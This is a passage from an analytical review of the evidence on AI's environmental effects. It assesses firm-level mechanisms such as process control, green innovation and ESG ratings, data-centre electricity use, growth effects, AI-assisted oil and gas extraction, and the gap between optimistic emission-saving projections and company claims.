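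### Governance, disclosure and finance

Li and colleagues measure governance with the Huazheng ESG rating. In their data, a firm with one AI patent is rated about 0.035 grades higher than a firm with none, which is close to the 0.033 grades that Shen and colleagues found for AI adoption.

Such a small rise in the rating probably can't explain much of the change in emissions. For it to account for AI's whole effect, one extra grade would have to improve the emission-cut score by 0.59, three-quarters of the average. The score varies widely between firms, so this isn't impossible, but Li and colleagues don't estimate how much an extra grade improves the score.

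Researchers also disagree about the direction of causation. Jing and Zhang treat green innovation as a cause of better ESG performance, while Li and colleagues treat ESG performance as a cause of lower emissions and write that it also encourages green innovation. Both accounts are plausible, and together they imply that green innovation and ESG performance reinforce each other. A regression that uses ratings, patents and emissions from the same year can't show which came first.

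Li and colleagues defend placing ESG performance before emissions by describing it as a strategic choice. That description may fit a decision to monitor the kilns, but it fits a Huazheng rating less well, because the rating partly reflects what the firm has already done. A factory that cuts emissions for any reason may therefore get a better rating. The researchers do warn against reading their results as "definitive causal pathways".

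Evidence for the finance channel is weaker. Cui found that firms in AI pilot zones got more outside financing, but the cause could be government support instead of AI. Convincing evidence would show that AI adopters borrowed on easier terms and then spent the money on cleaner equipment.

### Asking managers

Surveys can cover practices that annual reports leave out. *Driving Sustainability through Artificial Intelligence and Financial Innovation* uses answers from 267 Chinese firms, collected between July and October 2025. One senior manager at each firm rated the firm's AI use, green innovation, transparency and ESG performance, mostly on five-point scales. AI use had an estimated effect of 0.346 standard deviations on ESG performance, plus 0.122 through green innovation.

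The main problem is that the same person rated AI use, green innovation and ESG performance. Suppose the true scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of one point, but half of the managers optimistically add a point to every answer. Any two of the ratings would then have a correlation of 0.2, which in a sample of 267 is enough to make both steps of the mechanism statistically significant, even though none of the three variables affects another.

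To guard against shared bias, the researchers promised anonymity and put the questions in random order. They also checked whether a single factor explained most of the variation in the answers. The largest factor explained 17%, well below the usual warning level of 50%. But they acknowledge that this check is limited evidence, and in the example above a shared bias would account for only a fifth of the variation in each answer, which is also below 50%. They also caution against causal conclusions because they surveyed each firm only once.

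The survey's published figures are hard to reconcile. The correlations are 0.47 between AI and green innovation, 0.57 between AI and ESG performance, and 0.32 between green innovation and ESG performance. These imply that green innovation has an effect of only about 0.07 on ESG performance when AI is held constant. AI's indirect effect through green innovation would then be 0.47 × 0.07, or about 0.03, a quarter of the reported 0.122. The full model includes other variables, which could change this result. However, another table gives the link between green innovation and ESG performance as 0.82 after correcting for measurement error, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.32.

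The share of AI's effect that operates through green innovation also depends on the method, at 26% in the main model and 66% in the check that the researchers present as support. They report two response rates, 22% and 41.4%, and the first matches 267 replies from the 1,200 firms they selected.

In the survey, managers who rated their firm as more transparent also gave it higher social and governance scores, with effects of 0.33 and 0.39, but the effect on environmental performance was only 0.002. Financial innovation, such as green bonds and new lending technology, had a statistically insignificant effect of −0.12 on environmental performance. If managers' answers are accurate, transparency and financial innovation improve social and governance scores more than environmental performance.

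Interviews give a better idea of why companies adopt AI. For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) spoke to 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands between April and June 2024. Nine named efficiency as the main reason for adopting AI. Others mentioned hype, personal interest, security or quality, but nobody gave an environmental benefit as a main reason.

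AI's own footprint hardly affected their decisions either. All 11 knew that AI harms the environment, but only one worked for a company that monitored this harm, using a tool that estimates the carbon footprint of cloud computing. Four others tracked how much text their models processed, which could help them estimate emissions later. Six reported no efforts to reduce the impact. The rest mentioned steps such as choosing smaller models or using an ordinary dashboard when AI wasn't needed. A sustainability specialist at a bank said its AI board had judged the environmental impact to be very small, but the specialist disagreed.

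Some of the reasons were practical. Several people said the big technology companies don't disclose enough about their models' footprint. One consultant described IT staff who wanted to do less harm but didn't know how, and sustainability staff who knew what should change but couldn't implement it.

Sampatsing and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and the consulting firm Accenture, and most of the organisations were banks, consultancies or small AI companies. The answers may differ at a cement works, where energy is a large cost. But if efficiency is the usual motive, AI will save energy mainly where energy is expensive enough for managers to care. Elsewhere, managers looking for savings will probably start with staff time.

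### Which mechanisms have the best evidence

The table ranks the mechanisms by how well the evidence supports both steps:

| Rank | Mechanism | Does AI change it? | Does it then reduce environmental harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process control and energy management | yes, directly observed at plants | yes, metered electricity use fell |
| 2 | Productivity and resource allocation | probably | it can lower intensity, but total use may rise |
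| 3 | Green innovation | probably, though some patents may count twice | little reliable evidence, and the timing fits badly |
| 4 | Governance and disclosure | ratings rise slightly | unclear, because lower emissions can also raise ratings |
| 5 | Easier finance | some evidence from pilot zones | largely untested |
| 6 | Workforce skills | firms employ more graduates | almost no effect on ESG ratings in the fullest test |

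Green innovation ranks below productivity even though researchers have studied it in more of the panels. A productivity gain can reduce energy use per unit as soon as a firm changes its production, whereas a patented invention first has to become working equipment. Skills rank below finance because researchers have tested the skills channel and found very little, while the finance channel could still matter.

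## Effects beyond the adopting firm: computing, growth and fossil-fuel production

A firm that cuts its own emissions with AI can still cause emissions elsewhere. Its AI supplier uses electricity, AI may make the whole economy grow faster, and oil and gas companies can use AI to extract more fuel. For most adopting firms, the supplier's electricity adds little to emissions. Growth and cheaper fuel could matter far more, but the global estimates come from models and projections, and they range from an extra 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year to a saving of 5.4 billion.

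### Electricity for computing

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. Global use that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7%.

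These figures include data centres that store photos or run payroll systems. Data centres built for AI are growing faster. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. All data centres would then use 950 TWh, or about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

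The IEA estimates that the energy needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But a task such as making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query. *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* (Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI's total electricity use will rise about tenfold by 2050, even though energy per operation falls in all its scenarios.

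### What an ordinary firm adds

Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation of the IEA's work, shows simple text queries on a scale that ends at 0.4 watt-hours (Wh) and agent tasks on one that ends at 60 Wh. We can use these as rough upper values for a company with 100 office workers. Suppose each of them sends 20 text queries and sets five agent tasks a day, 220 days a year, and that each kWh causes 0.4 kg of CO2:

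| | Requests a year | Electricity | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text queries | 440,000 | 176 kWh | 0.07 tonnes |
| Agent tasks | 110,000 | 6,600 kWh | 2.64 tonnes |
| Total | 550,000 | 6,776 kWh | 2.7 tonnes |

Agent tasks make up a fifth of the requests but use 97% of the electricity, so the number of employees who use AI is a poor measure of a firm's footprint. The total emissions are about the same as those from two or three people flying across the Atlantic and back. They would add less than 0.1% to the tile factory's emissions.

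The true figure could be several times higher. If an agent task took 1,000 times as much energy as a text query, the company's total would be about 18 tonnes. The calculation also leaves out the manufacture of servers and chips. According to Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, emissions from making hardware and constructing buildings will approach half of AI's total as electricity gets cleaner. Even so, ignoring computing makes little difference to a study of ordinary adopters.

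Among the suppliers, by contrast, Google's emissions rose by nearly 50% between 2019 and 2023, mainly because its data centres used more energy (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, *Data, Power and Emissions*, 2025). Office queries at ordinary firms probably account for only a small part of data centres' total energy use, since a million companies like the one above would use 6.8 TWh, or 1.4% of the total.

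A supplier's accounts can also miss emissions, just as accounts that rely on green certificates can. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a technology company that claimed carbon-free power for a new data centre from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output didn't grow, so other customers had to draw on a grid where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of the electricity.

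### Faster economic growth

A more productive economy makes more things and uses more energy to make them. *Watts and bots* (Environmental Research Letters, 2025) estimates this effect for the US by combining data on each industry's economic activity with early estimates of how widely its workers would use AI. It puts the increase at 28 petajoules of energy and 896,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, or 0.03% of the country's energy use and 0.02% of its emissions. No single industry adds more than 272,000 tonnes. Anthony Harding, one of the researchers, called the increase modest but "meaningful" in IOP Publishing's *AI adoption in the US adds ~900,000 tons of CO₂ annually* (2025).

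The estimate of 28 petajoules (7.8 TWh) does not cover AI's whole footprint. It probably leaves out most of the computing, since data centres worldwide increased their energy use by about 70 TWh in 2025 alone. It also depends on early adoption estimates, so deeper use of AI would raise it.

Over a longer period, growth could have a much larger effect. John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk added AI to En-ROADS, a climate simulator. According to MIT Sloan, AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the simulator, and making AI four times more efficient barely changes that. But if AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. A strong carbon price and other climate policies could still keep warming below 2°C.

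The IEA expects a smaller effect, at least by 2035, when it estimates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by 1–4%. It expects most of that growth to be in office-based services and rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. The two estimates are hard to compare, since they cover different dates and amounts of growth. But by the IEA's reasoning, the effect depends on which industries and countries grow. A bank that earns 10% more may use hardly any more energy, whereas a tile maker that produces 10% more has to fire 10% more tiles.

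### Emissions where computing jobs grow

Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied past emissions rather than projecting future ones. They followed the 722 commuting zones of the mainland US, areas where most residents also work, from 2002 to 2022. They lacked local data on AI use, so they measured growth in 13 computing occupations instead, including programmers, data scientists and user-support staff. Hiring more user-support staff therefore counts as greater AI use, even if their jobs don't involve AI.

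A booming town might attract both programmers and traffic without one causing the other, so the researchers used an instrumental variable that predicts each zone's growth in computing jobs from its 1990 mix of industries and the national growth of such jobs in each industry. Emissions in the average zone fell by 25%, and the estimates imply that they would have fallen by 34% without growth in these jobs.

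Bonfiglioli and colleagues warn against applying these numbers to the whole country, because their method compares places with each other. Most of the effect came from population growth, and total emissions per person didn't change significantly. Suppose 5,000 people move from one zone to another for computing jobs and still emit 10 tonnes each. Emissions rise by 50,000 tonnes in the second zone and fall by the same amount in the first. The comparison would show that computing jobs raise local emissions, although the national total is unchanged.

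Electricity generation is an exception. Its emissions rose even per person where computing jobs grew faster, and so did the share of electricity from non-renewable sources. In a zone where computing jobs grew one standard deviation faster, this share rose by about 3 percentage points more. Non-renewable sources include nuclear power in these data, but the rise in emissions suggests that fossil fuels account for some of the increase.

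The researchers attribute this to data centres, which need a steady supply of power. They find that power plants closer to data centres emit more CO2 and rely more on non-renewable sources. However, zones with more computing jobs did not generate significantly more electricity, which is surprising if new data centres drove the change. The researchers also used a list of data centres operating today, so for earlier years they may have measured distances to data centres that did not yet exist.

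One of the study's checks makes the main result more credible. Growth in computing jobs between 2017 and 2022 did not predict changes in emissions between 2002 and 2007, as it might have if the same places had always been on a different path. But the data end just as generative AI arrived, so the study is mainly about the spread of computing in general.

### Cheaper oil and gas

Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and others studied AI in the oil and gas industry in a paper in npj Climate Action. In their model, AI adds 0.5 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Several news outlets reported in August 2026 that the study had appeared "in Nature", but npj Climate Action is a separate journal in the Nature group.

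The Alpines are former Microsoft employees who run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, a nonprofit that wants technology companies held accountable for helping fossil-fuel producers. They worked with researchers from Purdue University and an independent researcher, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026).

Their model simulates the world economy, with prices that adjust until supply matches demand in every market. In the model, AI makes fossil-fuel production and renewable energy more productive (Chandrashekar, 2026, *AI Productivity Gains Could Raise Emissions Across Energy-Intensive Manufacturing*). The model also covers power grids, shipping and energy-intensive industry. The researchers based the size of the productivity gains on existing data and forecasts, and varied AI use from none to heavy, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil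 and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*.

Cheaper extraction raises emissions by less than the initial increase in supply. Suppose AI lets oil companies offer 10% more oil at today's price. They have to lower the price to sell it. If each 1% price cut leads buyers to use 0.4% more and producers to supply 0.6% less, the price falls by 10% and consumption rises by 4%. The other 6% replaces oil that is no longer worth pumping.

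In the model, AI also makes renewable energy cheaper, but this cancels the effect only if renewables gain four to five times as much productivity as fossil fuels. One reason is that fossil fuels still supply over 80% of the world's primary energy, so the same percentage gain applies to far more energy. In *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*, Scotten (2026) cites Holly Alpine's further point that permits and regulation often hold back wind and solar projects, and that AI does little about either.

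Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell in the study's 64 scenarios only when AI brought no productivity gain for fossil fuels. But emissions would also fall if renewables gained more than four to five times as much as fossil fuels, so apparently none of the 64 scenarios combined a fossil-fuel gain with a large enough gain for renewables. How likely renewables are to gain that much depends on future inventions. The model doesn't estimate whether AI will speed up breakthroughs such as fusion or long-lasting energy storage, and Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised on the study, doubted that anyone could.

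The researchers compare the increase of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes with the current emissions of data centres, which it exceeds by a factor of 3 to 13. But they matched their model to the IEA's projections for 2035, when the IEA expects data centres to emit 350 million tonnes. The increase is only 1.3 to 5 times that amount.

The model in *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* leaves out methane and the emissions from data centres and from making computer hardware. Including these would probably raise the total, since oil and gas wells leak methane. A carbon fee reduced the increase in emissions but did not eliminate it.

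The evidence is weakest on how much AI helps oil companies. DIGIT, a technology news site, cites IEA estimates that AI can raise technically recoverable reserves by 5% and cut the cost of deepwater drilling by 10%. Other figures come from the industry. Devon Energy reported a 25% improvement in production after it began monitoring its rigs with machine learning, according to Scotten. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI could give access to another 470 billion barrels in existing fields, according to Inside Climate News. Companies have the same reasons to exaggerate gains in oil output as gains in energy efficiency. Oil that becomes recoverable may also stay in the ground if the price is too low.

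The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and studies of individual firms are poorly suited to detecting it. A hypothetical oil company pumps 10 million barrels a year and emits 20 kg of CO2 per barrel pumped. If AI cuts this to 18 kg and raises output by 5%, the company's own emissions fall from 200,000 to 189,000 tonnes. A study of Scopes 1 and 2 would therefore record an improvement in both intensity and total emissions. But burning a barrel of oil releases about 430 kg of CO2, so even if half of the extra oil replaces other companies' oil, total emissions from burning oil rise by over 100,000 tonnes.

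In response to the study, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, said that US producers are increasing output while reducing emissions. Emissions from production can fall while output rises, as in the example, but the claim doesn't cover emissions from customers burning the fuel.

### Projected savings

Other projections show AI cutting emissions by as much or more. According to Scotten, *Green and intelligent* (2025), by the economist Nicholas Stern and others, estimates that AI could cut emissions in the power, food and transport sectors by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035.

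The IEA's projections are lower. In a 2025 report cited by Abitbol and colleagues, the agency estimated that widespread use of AI could avoid more than 750 million tonnes of CO2 in industry by 2035. Allianz reports that the IEA's figure for the whole economy is 1.4 billion tonnes, and subtracts AI's own footprint to get a net saving of roughly 750 million tonnes. This matches the industry figure only by coincidence, because the industry figure is a gross saving. Allianz's subtraction implies a footprint of about 650 million tonnes, almost twice what the IEA expects from data centres in 2035, perhaps because Allianz includes hardware manufacturing.

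The IEA's projected saving of 750 million tonnes of CO2 in industry looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. The news reports on the fossil-fuel model imply that energy use causes about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If industry causes 30% of that, in line with its share of energy demand, the projected saving would require a 6.6% cut across all of industry. The French wastewater plants cut emissions from electricity by 6.0% with AI running all the time, and by 3.3% in practice. The average factory would therefore have to do about as well as these plants would with AI running all the time, though some processes may save more.

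Abitbol and colleagues made their own global estimate with DICE, a model that links the world economy to the climate. They assumed that AI permanently cuts emissions by 6% in three increasingly broad sets of activities. The tonnes in the table are rough conversions based on 38 billion tonnes of energy emissions:

| Where AI is used | Share of energy emissions | CO2 avoided a year | Gain in global welfare |
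|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater plants | 0.4% | 9 million tonnes | $149 billion |
| Also industrial drying and steel galvanising | 5% | 110 million tonnes | $1.8 trillion |
| All energy use | 100% | 2.3 billion tonnes | $36 trillion |

About half of each gain comes from less climate damage and half from cheaper energy. The first row is the closest to the evidence, but it too assumes that AI runs all the time at every plant in the world. Using the 3.3% that plants achieved in practice would cut the gain by almost half. In the second row, nearly all the additional emissions come from drying, which the researchers did not measure. The third row applies a result from air blowers to cars, home boilers and power stations. Abitbol and colleagues call these calculations "highly optimistic" about how fast the technology would spread.

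Adoption has been slow. Only about 4% of European utilities and manufacturers used AI to automate workflows or decisions in 2025, according to the Eurostat data that Abitbol and colleagues cite. An IEA survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier.

### Why the projections disagree

The global estimates answer different questions:

| Estimate | Change in CO2 a year | What it assumes |
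|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel model (Inside Climate News) | +0.47 to +1.8 billion tonnes | AI makes both fossil fuels and renewables more productive, and markets respond |
| IEA, industry only (Abitbol and colleagues) | −0.75 billion tonnes | industry adopts AI widely by 2035 |
| IEA, all sectors (Allianz) | −1.4 billion tonnes | the economy as a whole adopts AI widely by 2035 |
| *Green and intelligent* | −3.2 to −5.4 billion tonnes | power, food and transport achieve AI's potential by 2035 |

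The savings projections estimate what AI could save in factories and vehicles if people used it for that purpose. The fossil-fuel model estimates what companies would do to make money, and includes how prices would respond. Both could be right, because AI could save energy in factories while also making oil cheaper. But subtracting one figure from another would not give a reliable total, because the fossil-fuel model already includes some gains in industrial efficiency, and cheaper fuel would reduce the incentive to save it.

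Like cheaper fuel, faster economic growth could offset the energy savings from AI. In its 2026 analysis, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. If the IEA's growth effect of 1–4% is applied to the same total, faster growth would add about 4 to 17 EJ. The net effect could range from a saving of 9 EJ to an increase of 4 EJ, before counting the electricity for AI. The IEA also concludes that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

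Brian Janous, who runs a company that develops data centres, told Axios that clean technology would win anyway, so people should concentrate on how AI can help it. If he is right about clean technology, the fossil-fuel model's estimate of the harm is too high, because cheaper oil matters less when fewer people need oil. But a faster shift to clean power would also reduce the amount of CO2 that AI saves, since saving a kWh of clean electricity avoids little CO2, as happened at the French plants.

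### Optimism in research and in company claims

Most environmental research on AI reports positive effects, partly because researchers mainly study particular applications. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, 82% of the environmental studies described AI's effects as mainly positive and 8% as negative. The positive share was 92% among studies of applications and 53% among studies of the wider system. If the numbers of these two kinds of study were swapped and each kind's positive share stayed the same, the overall share would drop to about 62%.

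The reviewers searched only for work published by the end of 2024, before most of the research on growth and fossil fuels described above came out. They found that studies of water, materials, biodiversity and land use tended to be more negative than studies of energy and CO2, so the focus on energy may also make the overall findings look more optimistic.

Claims from companies often have weaker support. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 statements that AI benefits the climate, made by technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and by institutions including the IEA. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. The rest relied on weaker sources such as corporate websites.

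Environmental campaign groups commissioned and published the audit. They include Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation and Stand.earth, according to CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any*. The audit found that 74% of the claims didn't cite an academic paper, a group that would include a company's accurate report of its own meter readings. The campaigners' interest shows in how the results are presented. CAAD calls these claims "unproven", and Global Warming is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026) says the audit found them to be a "hoax".

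Crediting a tool with emissions cuts that might have happened without it is a more serious problem than a missing citation. Google said that its Solar API, a tool for mapping where solar panels could go, would help its partners cut emissions by six million tonnes. According to Global Warming is Real, that figure estimates all the emissions that the solar installations avoid. The tool's own effect is only the reduction beyond what installations built without it would have achieved, which could be much smaller.

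Joshi also separated older kinds of AI, such as image classification, from generative AI. Most of the claimed benefits came from the older kinds, and Joshi found no case in which a consumer product such as ChatGPT had cut emissions by a substantial and verifiable amount. Such cases may exist, because Joshi looked only at prominent public claims, but companies have a strong incentive to publicise them. The savings at the wastewater plants also come from small forecasting models rather than generative AI, which accounts for much of the new demand for data centres.
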